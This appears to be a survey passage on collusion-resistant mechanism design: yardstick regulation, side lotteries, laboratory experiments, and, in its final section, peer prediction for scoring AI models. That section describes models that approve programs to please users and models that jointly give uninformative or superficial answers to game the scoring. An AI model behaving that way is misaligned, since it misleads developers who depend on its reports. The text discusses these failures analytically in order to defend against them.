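This argument works for any q, so the buyer pays 100 per section whether q is 0.5 or 0.501, and the jump at zero correlation disappears. In Laffont and Martimort's model, too, the best mechanism changes smoothly as the correlation falls to zero. Risk aversion and limits on penalties also remove the jump, but this argument works even for risk-neutral agents who can pay any amount.

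The government in their model can also change how much it provides. When the correlation is weak, it provides the efficient amount if both agents report high values and less otherwise, because this gives a pair of agents less reason to understate a value. An agent with a high value still earns a rent.

The mechanism for weak correlation is also less vulnerable to false reports that agents make without an agreement. Besides the honest equilibrium, it has two others in which one agent always claims a low value and the other is honest. The agents' total expected gain is the same in all three, so as a pair they have no reason to switch from the honest one. In the original lottery, by contrast, both contractors preferred the equilibrium with false reports.

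### When costs are nearly always equal

Laffont and Martimort find that as the correlation between colluding agents' types becomes nearly perfect, the principal comes close to the outcome it could achieve if it knew those types. Collusion is not most damaging when the agents know almost everything about each other, because they still have something to hide from one another.

Their method carries over to the contractors. At q = 0.9, the buyer could offer these terms:

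| Reports | Sections built | Payment to each contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | Both | 99.90 |
| Both high | Both | 99.90 |
| One low, one high | Neither | 0.90 to the high-cost reporter; the low-cost reporter pays a fine of 311.10 |

An honest high-cost contractor breaks even on average, since it loses 0.10 nine times in ten and gains 0.90 one time in ten. An honest low-cost contractor earns 4.80 on average and would earn the same by claiming a high cost.

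When their costs differ, contractors that report honestly lose a combined 310.20. If both claimed high costs, they would together gain 39.80, so a third party would want to arrange this. But a high-cost contractor breaks even without a pact and would lose 0.10 every time under a pact always to report high costs. It will join only if a low-cost partner pays it at least 1 whenever their costs differ. A low-cost contractor would rather tell the third party that its own cost is high, because it then avoids paying the 1 and has a nine-in-ten chance of receiving it. The pact fails because both contractors always claim high costs to the third party, so neither agrees to pay the compensation. Laffont and Martimort's conditions imply that no other side contract would do better.

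The buyer gains 105.6 per section from these terms, compared with 100 from a flat price. The buyer gives up some valuable work, but only when the costs differ. That becomes rare as q approaches 1, and the buyer's gain approaches the full 120.

The fine falls on an honest contractor whose neighbour happens to have a different cost, and it must grow as the correlation rises, reaching about 3,900 at q = 0.99. A cap on losses would prevent the buyer from imposing it. Contractors could also always report a high cost, which is another equilibrium under these terms and would earn a low-cost contractor 39.90. The result therefore depends on contractors returning to honest reports if they fail to sign a side contract.

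The pact fails only if the third party also cannot verify the contractors' costs. If it could, it would make the low-cost contractor pay and the pact would hold. Laffont and Martimort show that when the pact holds, the government has to provide the same amount whether one agent or both report a low value, so it makes much less use of their reports. In the limit, it does no better than if it dealt with a single agent that owned both firms.

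Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, finds that the benefit of yardstick competition vanishes when correlation is nearly perfect, the opposite of Laffont and Martimort's conclusion. He had already drawn this contrast in the working-paper version (Tangerås 1999). In his model, firms sign their side contract *before* they learn their productivity and can't communicate afterwards.

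Timing matters because, before the contractors learn their costs, they are identical and have nothing to hide from each other. On the terms in the table, a pact always to report high costs is worth 39.90 to a contractor half the time and −0.10 the other half, an average of 19.90, compared with 2.40 for honest reporting. Both therefore sign, and a contractor that later turns out to have a high cost can't withdraw. When the correlation is nearly perfect, the ban on later communication doesn't protect the buyer either, because each contractor can work out the other's cost from its own. The two can then follow any joint plan without communicating, as a single owner of both sections could, and the buyer again has to pay 100 for each.

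Both results are correct under their own assumptions, and which one applies depends on whether firms can collude before they learn their costs. Two contractors who meet for the first time on one project may already know their costs when they get a chance to collude. Firms that face the same regulator for decades can agree today about costs they won't learn for years. Tangerås's assumption fits these firms better, so the high correlation that makes them look ideal for yardstick competition doesn't reliably indicate how much the comparison will save.

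Tangerås also finds that collusion harms society only if the firms can commit to side payments. In the earlier agreement, anyone who reported a low cost owed the other 1. That commitment matters even if no money changes hands, because without it a low-cost contractor would break the agreement to gain 0.20. A regulator that could reliably detect payments between firms would therefore have much less to fear from collusion. A regulator that can't has to change the yardstick, letting less productive firms depart further from efficiency and holding more productive ones closer to it.

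Payment based on observed costs makes collusion harder in one respect, because a firm must actually incur a high cost for the regulator to observe one. In the earlier yardstick example, each firm served 100 units and could cut its unit cost from 20 to 10 at a burden of 500. Suppose this burden is managerial effort that doesn't appear in the accounts, and the regulator pays a fixed 500 for it. If both firms make the effort, each breaks even, and if neither does, each gains 500. But a firm that makes the effort alone gains 1,000, while the other loses 500. Each firm is therefore tempted to break an agreement to keep costs high, so without an enforceable contract, collusion over costs depends on the firms meeting again.

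### Leaving nothing to collude over

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, show that a principal can often avoid any loss from collusion. They begin with a buyer that needs one item from either of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the item is worth more than 2 to the buyer. In a second-price auction, honest suppliers bid their costs and the buyer pays two thirds on average. Colluding suppliers would first hold a private auction for the right to bid unopposed. The loser would then bid 1 in the official auction, so the buyer would pay 1.

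The buyer can instead pay a fixed two thirds to the *losing* bidder, which must then pay the winner its bid for doing the job. Without collusion, a supplier whose cost is θ bids 1/2 + θ/3. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The cheaper supplier does the work for 0.6 and makes a profit of 0.3, and the other keeps the remaining 0.067 of the buyer's payment. Because that payment doesn't depend on the bids and the cheaper supplier already gets the job, the suppliers can't raise their joint profit by colluding.

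Che and Kim describe this as selling the firm to the agents. They prove that the method works whenever types are independent and everyone is risk-neutral. The principal can take any mechanism that works without collusion and redesign the payments so that agents of each type still expect the same amount but the principal's payoff is the same in every outcome. The principal doesn't need to know who organises the coalition, whose interests it serves or whether its members reallocate the work among themselves.

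This is less obvious when the original mechanism gives up some worthwhile trade to reduce rents. The agents now keep everything above a fixed amount, so they would like to restore that trade. But to do so, they would need honest reports from one another, which means giving one another information rents. What remains after they have paid the principal isn't enough to cover those rents.

The method generally fails with correlated types and only two agents. When both of our contractors' sections are always built, keeping the buyer's payoff constant requires keeping the total payment constant, so any penalty one contractor pays goes to the other. The contractor whose report is used to check the other's then profits when the two reports don't match. With more agents, the buyer can pass the penalty to one whose report wasn't used to determine it.

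Che and Kim make this precise by counting payments and equations. With two agents of two types each, the principal sets 8 payments, one per agent for each pair of types. These must satisfy 12 equations, which fix what each type expects from reporting honestly and from each possible lie, and what the principal receives in each outcome. Adding a third agent with three types gives 36 payments and only 29 equations. Some equations may conflict, so the count alone doesn't prove that a solution exists. But Che and Kim's exact condition holds for almost every pattern of correlation among four or more agents, and among three if at least one has more than two types. In those cases, the principal can extract the full surplus even if all the agents collude.

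Laffont and Martimort's pessimistic result about weak correlation therefore depends on there being only two agents. Suppose four contractors each have a section to build, and the correlation among their costs satisfies Che and Kim's condition. The buyer can pay a total of 320, the average total cost of the four sections, whatever the contractors report, and use the reports only to divide it so that each type expects to be paid exactly its own cost.

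But if all four contractors have high costs, they spend 400 and lose 80 between them. They accept the contract because each knows only its own cost when it signs. If they could compare costs first, they would refuse together whenever their total cost was above 320. Like Laffont and Martimort, Che and Kim rule this out by assuming that the coalition forms only after everyone has accepted the contract.

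They also assume that the coalition includes everyone. Two of the four contractors might collude at the expense of the other two, who could then refuse to take part. When types are independent, Che and Kim's method also works against such a coalition, provided the principal can identify two of its members and the original mechanism keeps every agent honest and willing to take part in every outcome. The method doesn't extend to smaller coalitions when types are correlated. A buyer that relies on correlation is therefore protected if all its suppliers collude, but may still be vulnerable if only two of them do.

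### Repeated auctions and lists of suspects

A seller can also use future auctions against a cartel, even if the bidders' values are independent. In Larionov's *Essays in Mechanism Design* (2022), a seller holds a first-price auction with the same bidders in every period. Each bidder's value for the object is either high or low and is drawn afresh for every auction. The seller can set only a reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept, and can't commit to future reserve prices.

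In Larionov's model, the seller sets the reserve price above the low value and expects everyone to bid. A bidder with a low value risks winning at a loss, which is in effect a fee for staying in later auctions, when its value may be high. If anyone abstains, the seller raises future reserve prices so high that the bidders can expect no further profit. A cartel would do best if low-value bidders stayed out and high-value bidders offered only the reserve price, but the punishment makes this no more profitable than bidding as the seller expects. As the bidders become more patient, the seller's revenue approaches the full surplus.

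Patience usually helps a cartel, because members who care about the future are less likely to cheat on one another. In Larionov's model, patience also strengthens the seller's threat. But Larionov considers only symmetric collusion, in which bidders with the same value behave alike, so the result doesn't cover cartels whose members take turns winning. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn found earlier that such rotation can survive in repeated auctions. Larionov defends the restriction by arguing that complicated schemes require explicit coordination, which competition authorities can detect more easily.

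A seller may also have some idea of who is colluding. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, assume that a machine-learning classifier labels each bidder as a likely colluder or not, for example from records of past auctions. The seller has several identical items, and each bidder wants one. It sets a single price using only bids from bidders labeled honest who won't win at that price. It offers the items first to the bidders labeled honest, then offers any that remain to the suspects at the same price. If the labels are correct, neither the cartel nor any other bidder gains by misreporting, because winners' bids don't affect the price and suspects' bids don't affect who is served first.

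Honest bidders still have no reason to lie when the classifier makes mistakes, and Kudva and colleagues derive lower bounds on the value the auction creates. The bounds suggest that wrongly accusing an honest bidder does more harm than missing a colluder. The auction achieves this robustness by giving up full extraction, since winners keep whatever the item is worth to them above the price.

A buyer could use similar labels in the contractor scheme by checking a suspect only against trusted contractors. Two suspects would then have no influence on each other's pay. But the more serious error would probably be reversed, with wrongly trusting a colluder doing more harm than wrongly suspecting an honest contractor. A trusted colluder could vouch for its partner by reporting a high cost every time, while suspecting an honest contractor would only remove one possible check on the others.

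## Experiments on collusion under yardstick regulation

When each firm's price depends on its peers' costs, all the firms can gain by letting their costs rise together. The yardstick then rises too, so no firm looks worse than the others or loses money. They can do this without a side contract as long as each expects that cutting its costs now would lose it more later than it gains today.

In the earlier example, two firms can each make an effort to cut their unit cost from 20 to 10. Each gains 500 a period if neither makes the effort and nothing if both do, while a firm that makes it alone gains 1,000. A firm that abandons collusion therefore gains an extra 500 once, but loses 500 in every later period if the other firm responds by keeping its own costs down permanently.

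How heavily the later losses count depends on the discount factor δ, which is what a payment of 1 next period is worth to the firm today. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, use the standard condition for collusion to last:

$$\frac{V_C}{1-\delta}\ge V_D+\frac{\delta V_N}{1-\delta}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{V_D-V_C}{V_D-V_N}$$

V_C is a firm's gain per period from colluding, V_D its gain in the period when it defects, and V_N its gain per period after collusion ends. In the example, the critical discount factor is 500/1,000, or 0.5. At an interest rate of 5%, δ is 0.95 if the other firm can respond within a year and 0.78 if it takes five years. Both exceed the critical value, so patient firms could sustain collusion in either case.

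Including a firm's own cost in the average weakens its incentive to cut costs but doesn't change the critical discount factor here. A firm that deviates from collusion would cut its unit cost only to 15 and gain an extra 125, but the end of collusion would also cost it only 125 a period. Economists have turned to experiments because the condition isn't enough to predict what firms will do. Cutting costs in every period remains an equilibrium however patient they are.

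### Leaving out a firm's own cost

In *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004) put students at Tilburg University in pairs, with each student running a local monopoly for 50 rounds. In every round, both students chose a unit cost c of up to 25, learned their price caps, and then set their prices. Each earned their profit plus 40c − c² points. The added points represent the easier life of a manager who doesn't press costs down. This benefit was largest at a cost of 20, while the efficient cost was 4. For 16 pairs, the price cap was the other firm's cost, and for 13 pairs it was the mean of both firms' costs. The procedure had no stage for talking, but students could work out each other's costs from the price cap.

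| | Cap is the other firm's cost | Cap is the mean of both costs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost without cooperation | 4 | 13.1 |
| Points per round without cooperation | 144 | 353 |
| Points per round if both choose 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Points for breaking ranks once | 544 | 441 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Average number of rounds in which both chose 20 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Predicted welfare without cooperation, as a share of the maximum | 100% | 91% |
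| Welfare achieved | 76% | 88% |

Excluding a firm's own cost from its yardstick increases the gain from deviating, but it also makes the loss of collusion much more harmful to the firm. Demand responded to price in this experiment, and the second effect was stronger, so the critical discount factor, above which firms can sustain collusion, is lower. The students colluded more under this rule, as predicted. Only 19% of pairs never reached perfect collusion in any round, compared with more than 60% of the pairs whose own costs counted.

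If every pair had colluded perfectly, welfare would have been 73% of the maximum, the same as if the regulator had reimbursed each firm's costs. The yardstick that is best in theory produced about a ninth of its predicted improvement over that level, while the weaker yardstick produced more than half of that same improvement.

Average costs began at about 13 under both rules and then rose, reaching 18.4 by round 40 under the rule that excluded a firm's own cost from its cap. Costs fell in the last few rounds, when the students knew the experiment was about to end. This suggests they understood that their cooperation depended on future rounds, although Potters and colleagues found no sign that the students punished each other as strictly as the formula assumes.

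Potters and colleagues suggest that clearer signals may have helped participants collude. If a firm's own cost can't raise its own price cap, choosing a high cost benefits only the other firm, so it looks like an offer to cooperate. When the cap is the mean of the firms' costs, the same choice might be ordinary self-interest. Students whose cost had been lower than their partner's raised it in the next round by an average of 2.7 when their own cost didn't affect their cap, and by 1.3 when the cap was the mean.

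### Four ways to set the yardstick

The experiment at Tilburg covered only pairs of equal firms. At the University of Groningen, Dijkstra and colleagues had 132 students play in pairs in which one firm was twice as large as the other. They compared four price caps: the size-weighted average of both firms' costs, the unweighted average, the other firm's cost, and the lower of the two costs (best practice).

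Before each round, the students could chat anonymously about anything except who they were. They then chose a unit cost between 1 and 20 and saw everyone's choice. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and from the 20th onwards the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Demand was fixed, and a firm's payoff per unit, including the benefit of slack, was its price minus c²/24, where c was its unit cost. Colluding firms would earn the most by all choosing a cost of 12.

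Without cooperation, a firm does best to choose a cost equal to 12 times its own weight in the average. The large firm therefore chooses 8 and the small one 4 under the weighted average, and both choose 6 under the unweighted one. If its own cost doesn't count toward the average, a firm chooses the lowest cost allowed.

| Price cap | Predicted price without collusion | Critical discount factor | Average price | Rounds with full collusion | Average price in other rounds |
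|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 6.67 | 1.00 | 10.76 | 43.4% | 9.76 |
| Unweighted average | 6.00 | 0.50 | 10.99 | 71.2% | 8.59 |
| Other firm's cost | 1.00 | 0.50 | 9.80 | 56.1% | 7.12 |
| Best practice | 12.00 | 0 | 11.65 | 92.0% | 7.11 |

The critical discount factor of 1 under the weighted average comes from the small firm. If both firms collude, it earns 12 − 6 = 6 per unit. If they compete, the large firm's cost of 8 keeps the price at 6.67, and the small firm's own cost of 4 reduces this by only 0.67, so it again earns 6. Because a breakdown of collusion would not lower its profit, the small firm will not stay in the cartel, however patient it is. The large firm would stay at any discount factor above 0.25.

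Dijkstra and colleagues could therefore predict only part of the ranking of prices. Best practice should lead to the highest prices, because it gives the highest price without collusion and makes collusion easiest. The unweighted average should lead to higher prices than the other firm's cost, because collusion is equally easy under both but competition lowers prices less under the unweighted average. The weighted average could rank anywhere below best practice, since it makes collusion hardest but gives a fairly high price when firms compete.

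Both predictions held, although the difference between best practice and the unweighted average was significant only at the 10% level. Prices under the weighted average did not differ significantly from those under either the unweighted average or the other firm's cost.

### Why best practice performs worst

If the regulator sets every firm's price at the lowest cost in the industry, the lowest-cost firm receives a price equal to its own cost. It is then in the same position as a firm whose costs the regulator reimburses, even though the rule sounds like the toughest available. Suppose both firms have a cost of 12 and earn 6 per unit. If one cuts its cost to 11, the price also falls to 11, and its payoff drops to 5.96, while the other firm's drops to 5. Deviating from collusion hurts both firms immediately, which is why the critical discount factor is zero.

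Costs could settle anywhere up to 12 under this rule, since a firm that raised its cost alone would bear the whole increase. But firms prefer 12, and neither has a reason to cheat once they agree on it. The chat helped the students reach this outcome in 92% of rounds. A benchmark such as Ofwat's upper quartile is less exposed, because a company that sets it and keeps cutting costs can push it down only as far as the next company's score.

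### Equal and unequal firms

Dijkstra and colleagues then compared the weighted average with a cap based only on the other firms' costs in five industries. This part involved 423 students, including those from the matching treatments above.

| Relative sizes of firms | Price, weighted average | Price, other firms only | Full collusion, weighted average | Full collusion, other firms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
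| 4, 4, 4 | 11.00 | 10.48 | 71.7% | 62.8% |
| 6, 3, 3 | 10.04 | 8.45 | 58.1% | 26.3% |
| 6, 4, 2 | 9.48 | 9.06 | 34.4% | 44.0% |
| 6, 6 | 10.32 | 10.73 | 56.2% | 73.8% |
| 8, 4 | 10.76 | 9.80 | 43.4% | 56.1% |
| All | 10.32 | 9.71 | 52.8% | 52.8% |

The pair of equal firms matches the industry that Potters and colleagues studied, and the result is in the same direction as theirs. Excluding a firm's own cost led to more collusion and a slightly higher price, though neither difference is statistically significant. In the other four industries, excluding it led to a lower price. The results of the two experiments therefore differ much less than their conclusions do.

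Two features of the Tilburg experiment also made collusion relatively easier when the cap excluded a firm's own cost. First, demand responded to price. With the fixed demand used in Groningen, the critical factor for two equal firms is 0.50 under both rules. Second, the students in Tilburg had to communicate through their choices of cost, so a clear signal helped them more than it helped students who could type a proposal.

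The experiments also use different measures of success. Potters and colleagues emphasise total welfare, which includes the managers' benefit from slack, while Dijkstra and colleagues emphasise the price consumers pay. With the Groningen payoffs, a cost of c reduces total welfare by c²/24 per unit. Two equal firms that spend half their time at a cost of 12 and half at 1 produce the same average price as two that always choose 6.5, but their average loss is about 3.0 rather than 1.8. Potters and colleagues found that excluding a firm's own cost led most pairs either to almost perfect collusion or, for a while, to real competition. A rule with such extreme results will therefore look better when judged by average prices than by total welfare.

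Across all five industries, full collusion was equally common under both rules, so the lower price came entirely from the other rounds, where the price averaged 7.29 instead of 8.61. But not all of those rounds were competitive. If one of two equal firms kept its cost at 12 while the other cut its cost to 1, the average price was 6.5 and the round did not count as full collusion. The overall difference in price is significant only at the 10% level.

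The case for excluding a firm's own cost is therefore moderate, and strongest where firms differ in size or there are more than two of them. Even then, prices fell only about a fifth of the way from 12, the price under simple reimbursement, to the theoretical prediction of 1. Collusion would be harder for real firms in some respects, because they risk prosecution, which the students did not, and can't tell as easily whether a rival's cost reflects a decision or bad luck.

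A companion study, *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2017), examines how the number and sizes of firms affect collusion when the cap is the weighted average. It finds that adding equal firms can make collusion easier, even though larger groups usually find it harder to agree. The table shows that three equal firms colluded in 71.7% of rounds and two in 56.2%. With three firms, each has less influence on its own price, so competition would drive costs lower and each firm would lose more if collusion broke down. But each firm also gains more by deviating, and the critical discount factor in the experiment is 0.50 in both cases, so patience alone can't explain the difference.

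The companion study also finds that differences in size hinder collusion and lead to lower prices, though the effect on price is clear only among three firms. With two firms, the unequal pair colluded less than the equal pair but still had a higher average price, because the large firm kept its costs up even when it competed. A regulator may therefore face a trade-off, since firms of similar size are attractive for comparison but also collude more easily.

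### Rewarding the firm that tells the truth

A regulator might try to break up a cartel by making defection more profitable. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) studies this in a theoretical model with two firms. In every period, each firm reports to the regulator whether industry conditions are good or bad. Conditions are the same for both firms, so if the reports differ, one firm must be lying. Good conditions make a cost target easier to reach, so both firms gain by reporting bad ones.

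If the regulator only fines the liar, collusion always lasts. A firm that tells the truth gives up its rent now and in future, and the fine on the other firm does it no good. If the regulator also pays the truthful firm a reward A, collusion lasts only if

$$\delta\ge\frac{A-r}{A}$$

where r is the rent from one successful joint lie. A larger reward means that firms must be more patient to keep colluding.

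But a large enough reward would tempt firms to claim good conditions when conditions are bad. Suppose effort e lowers a firm's cost by e at a burden of e²/200, and the regulator wants an effort of 100 and pays 50 for it. If good conditions lower costs by 50, a firm that hides them can meet its target with an effort of 50, at a burden of 12.5, so r is 37.5. A firm that falsely claimed good conditions would need an effort of 150, at a burden of 112.5, and would lose 62.5. The reward can therefore be as high as 62.5, and collusion then lasts if δ is at least 0.4. If good conditions lower costs by only 20, the threshold at the highest possible reward is 0.18.

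Firms that meet over many years are probably more patient than either figure. The reward doesn't help in the contractor example, where effort plays no part, because a low-cost contractor gains 40 by lying and a high-cost one would claim a low cost for any reward above 40.

Chong and Huet therefore consider auctioning the regional monopolies from time to time. Colluding firms would share the two regions. A firm that broke ranks would bid honestly, earn no rent in the period of the auction, and then run both regions for the next n periods. With no other firm to contradict it, it could collect the rent in both, but it would earn none after the next auction. Collusion breaks down if

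$$2\delta(1-\delta^{n})>1$$

If n is 1 or 2, this never happens. If n is 10, it happens for discount factors between about 0.50 and 0.92. Less patient firms don't want to give up the rent in the period of the auction, and more patient ones value the rents they would earn after the next auction. The auctions also have a drawback, since a firm that breaks the collusion leaves the regulator with no other firm to compare it with for n periods.

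### A laboratory test of full extraction

The experiments in Tilburg and Groningen concern costs that firms actually incur, whereas Crémer and McLean's scheme relies on reports. Crémer and McLean wrote that they knew of no way to test whether it would work. *An Experimental Study of Crémer–McLean Auctions* (Nishimura, 2022) tested it by giving subjects their values and telling them exactly how those values were correlated.

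The experiment had 150 subjects, nearly all undergraduates at Kansai University. Each pair bid for an item in 40 successive auctions. A bidder's value was 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and the other bidder had the same value with probability 0.4 and each of the other four values with probability 0.15. Some pairs played a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, and others a second-price auction. Both auctions included side lotteries that would leave honest bidders with an average surplus of zero. In the second-price version, the lottery depended only on the other bidder's bid:

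| Other bidder's bid | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery payment | +18 | +12 | 0 | −18 | −42 |

If everyone had bid honestly, the seller would have earned 26 on average. Actual revenue was 24% above the equilibrium level in the first-price auction and 83% above it in the second-price auction, because subjects in both often bid more than the item was worth to them. Overbidding became slightly less common with experience in the first-price auction but persisted to the end in the second-price auction, even though honest bidding was the best choice there whatever the other bidder did.

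Bidders lost money on average and could not refuse to take part, so the extra revenue doesn't mean that the scheme worked better than promised. Nishimura expects that bidders would have stayed out at least sometimes if they could have. The experiment therefore tests how people bid under the scheme, but not whether they would accept it.

The bidders also erred by bidding too high, whereas collusion called for low bids. Two bidders who always bid zero in the second-price auction would each have received 18 from the lottery and, half the time, an item worth 20 on average, for an average total of 28 per round. Each pair had 40 rounds to discover this. Nishimura suggests that spite may explain part of the high bidding, because raising a bid from 0 to 40 reduces the other bidder's lottery payment by 60.

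Similar lotteries have worked surprisingly well when they did not depend on another person's report. Nishimura describes experiments by Krajbich and colleagues, published in 2009 and 2017, on groups deciding whether to pay for a public good. Each person's tax depended partly on a noisy signal of what the good was worth to them. The signal came from a brain scan in the first study and a computer simulation in the second, and nobody could manipulate it. The results suggest that people can respond sensibly to a lottery based on correlated information when their report isn't checked by another player with their own interests.

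## Scoring AI models against one another's answers

A developer who asks an AI model whether a program is safe to run may have no practical way to check the answer, since the program may be too long for the developer's staff to read. The model may also have learned to approve programs because users like approval. But several other models, trained on much of the same data, can probably also tell whether the program is safe. The developer can ask each model separately and score every answer by how well it fits the others.

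This is *peer prediction*, which scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other agents' answers, so the scorer doesn't need to know the truth. Like the side lottery, it makes an agent's payment depend on its peers' reports. But the buyer used the lottery to take back the rent a contractor earned from its private cost, whereas peer prediction pays agents for their private information, and the principal doesn't mind if they profit from it. A model has no use for money, but a developer can train it to produce higher-scoring answers more often, which has a similar effect.

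### Paying for a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed the original method for reviews of products, papers and proposals, and they name Crémer and McLean's work as one of its precursors. Their numerical example also works for two models that review the same program. The program is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Each model finds no problem in 85% of sound programs and 45% of faulty ones, so it finds no problem in 65% of programs overall. Among sound programs, and likewise among faulty ones, one model's findings don't depend on the other's.

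The chance that the second model found a problem is only 0.46 if the first found one, and 0.29 if the first did not. If the developer rewarded the models simply for agreeing, a model that found a problem would therefore do best to approve the program.

Miller and colleagues instead treat each model's report as a forecast of the other's. If a model rejects the program, the developer scores it as though it had forecast a 0.46 chance that the other model would reject it too. If the model approves the program, the developer uses a 0.29 chance of rejection. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the other model's actual report.

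| Report | Score if the other approves | Score if the other rejects | Average for a model that found a problem | Average for a model that found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| Reject | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 | −0.66 |

If the other model is honest, a model scores higher on average by being honest in both cases, because the logarithm is a *proper scoring rule*, under which an agent does best on average by giving the forecast it believes. Compared with approving a program, rejecting it scores 0.28 less if the other model approves and 0.46 more if the other model rejects. Rejecting raises the expected score only for a model that found a problem.

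The developer can add 1.24 to every score so that none is negative, which avoids the problem that capped losses caused for full surplus extraction. It can also multiply the scores to outweigh a competing reward. Suppose a model also earned a reward of 1 from pleased users whenever it approved a program. A model that finds a problem gains less than 0.07 by being honest, so the developer would have to multiply the scores by roughly 15.

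The developer has to know all these probabilities, although it could estimate them from past reviews. The method also goes wrong if an agent has other information about what its peer will report. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal and may report their opinion instead of her own. They suggest asking her for both opinions. A language model that has learned both a popular misconception and the truth could be in the same position.

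### The same answer every time

Suppose both models approve every program without reading it. Each then scores −0.34 on every program, whereas honest reviewing averages −0.63. A model that deviated by rejecting a program would score −0.62, so neither has a reason to deviate. Approving everything is therefore an equilibrium in which both models score higher than they would by reviewing honestly, and the developer learns nothing about the programs from their answers.

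For years, the main weakness of scoring agents against one another's answers was that they could all score higher by coordinating on uninformative answers than by being honest, according to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016). The paper cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that this problem is unavoidable with two agents, one question and two possible answers. In that setting, any scheme that asks only for the answer and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher payoff.

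Experiments with people have given mixed results on how much empty answers matter in practice. Shnayder and colleagues find the evidence that they do matter compelling, but mention a study in which they didn't seem to be a problem. Its participants had many possible answers to choose from, which made it harder to settle on the same one.

A principal can reward the honest equilibrium more than any other, even with a single question. But Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, point out that the first scheme to do this requires the principal to know the full prior.

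### Surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, published in 2004, works without that knowledge. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is surprisingly common, meaning more frequent than the respondents predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the score of a respondent who gives answer k as

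$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

where x̄_j is the share of respondents who gave answer j, ȳ_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y_j is the respondent's own prediction. The first term is the information score, which depends on the respondent's answer. The second rewards an accurate prediction, and α sets its weight.

Suppose a large number of models review the program from the earlier example. Those that find a problem predict that 46% will reject the program, and the others predict 29%. If all of them are honest, the information scores are these:

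| Program | Share rejecting it | Predicted share (geometric mean) | Score for rejecting | Score for approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15% | 31% | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Faulty | 55% | 37% | +0.38 | −0.30 |

When a model finds a problem, the probability that the program is faulty is 0.79, so the model's expected score is 0.15 for rejecting the program and −0.19 for approving it. When a model finds no problem, its expected score is 0.04 for approving the program and −0.34 for rejecting it. The developer can compute the scores from the answers and predictions alone.

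If every model approves the program and predicts that all the others will, approval is exactly as common as predicted and everyone scores zero. When α is 1, the scores always add up to zero, so honest respondents also average zero and gain nothing as a group by being honest. When α is 0.5, honest respondents average about 0.04, more than respondents who all give the same answer. But the theory requires a large group whose members can predict one another reasonably well.

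### Agreement beyond chance

A developer that has several similar programs to review can remove the reward for uninformative agreement without asking for predictions. A method that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013 adds 1 to two agents' scores if their reports on one program match, and subtracts 1 if one agent's report on a second program matches the other's report on a third. The agents don't know which programs the developer will use for each comparison.

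Honest models in the example agree 62.5% of the time when they judge the same program. They agree 54.5% of the time when they judge different programs, because both approve most programs. Each therefore earns the difference, 0.08 on average. If both approve everything, they agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and earn nothing.

With more than two possible answers, rewarding only exact agreement can go wrong because different answers may also be correlated. When one essay marker gives a 4, for example, another may be more likely than usual to give a 5 as well as a 4. Shnayder and colleagues propose the Correlated Agreement mechanism, which counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than by chance. The designer needs to know only which pairs of answers meet this test, not how often they occur. Honest reporting then scores at least as high as any other joint strategy,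 and strictly higher than answering without looking at the work.

Some misreports may still score as well as the truth. If 4 and 5 are positively correlated with exactly the same other marks, a marker loses nothing by reporting every 5 as a 4. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states the condition that rules this out: no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations.

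Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, uses a determinant to measure how much two agents' answers have in common. For two possible answers, the probabilities of the four combinations of reports form a square table, and the determinant is the product of the two agreeing entries minus the product of the two disagreeing ones. For the two honest models this is

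$$0.4625\times 0.1625-0.1875\times 0.1875=0.04$$

If either model's answers don't depend on the program, the determinant is zero. The developer counts how often each combination of answers occurs in two separate batches of programs and scores each model by the product of the two batches' determinants.

If a model reports the opposite of what it finds on every program, both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, two models that both invert their answers likewise score as much as two honest ones. A developer could detect the inversion with a few programs it had already checked.

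A bigger difficulty is that the models may base their answers on something easier to observe than the program's quality. Suppose half the programs are long, and both models reject every long one. They always agree on the same program and agree half the time on different ones, so each earns 0.5, about six times as much as an honest model earns. These methods reward information the agents share, whether or not the principal wanted it. Shnayder and colleagues discuss this objection. Gao and others raised it in 2016 and proposed checking a random sample of reports against the truth.

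### A weak model scoring stronger ones

The methods described so far suit short answers from a fixed list. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) extends peer prediction to answers of several hundred words, including the reasoning. It uses a small language model to supply the probabilities, since a language model can assign a probability to any text.

The method needs at least two participants, whose answers it compares, and one such model, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert. The score of participant s, measured against participant t, is

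$$\ln \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln \Pr(A_t)$$

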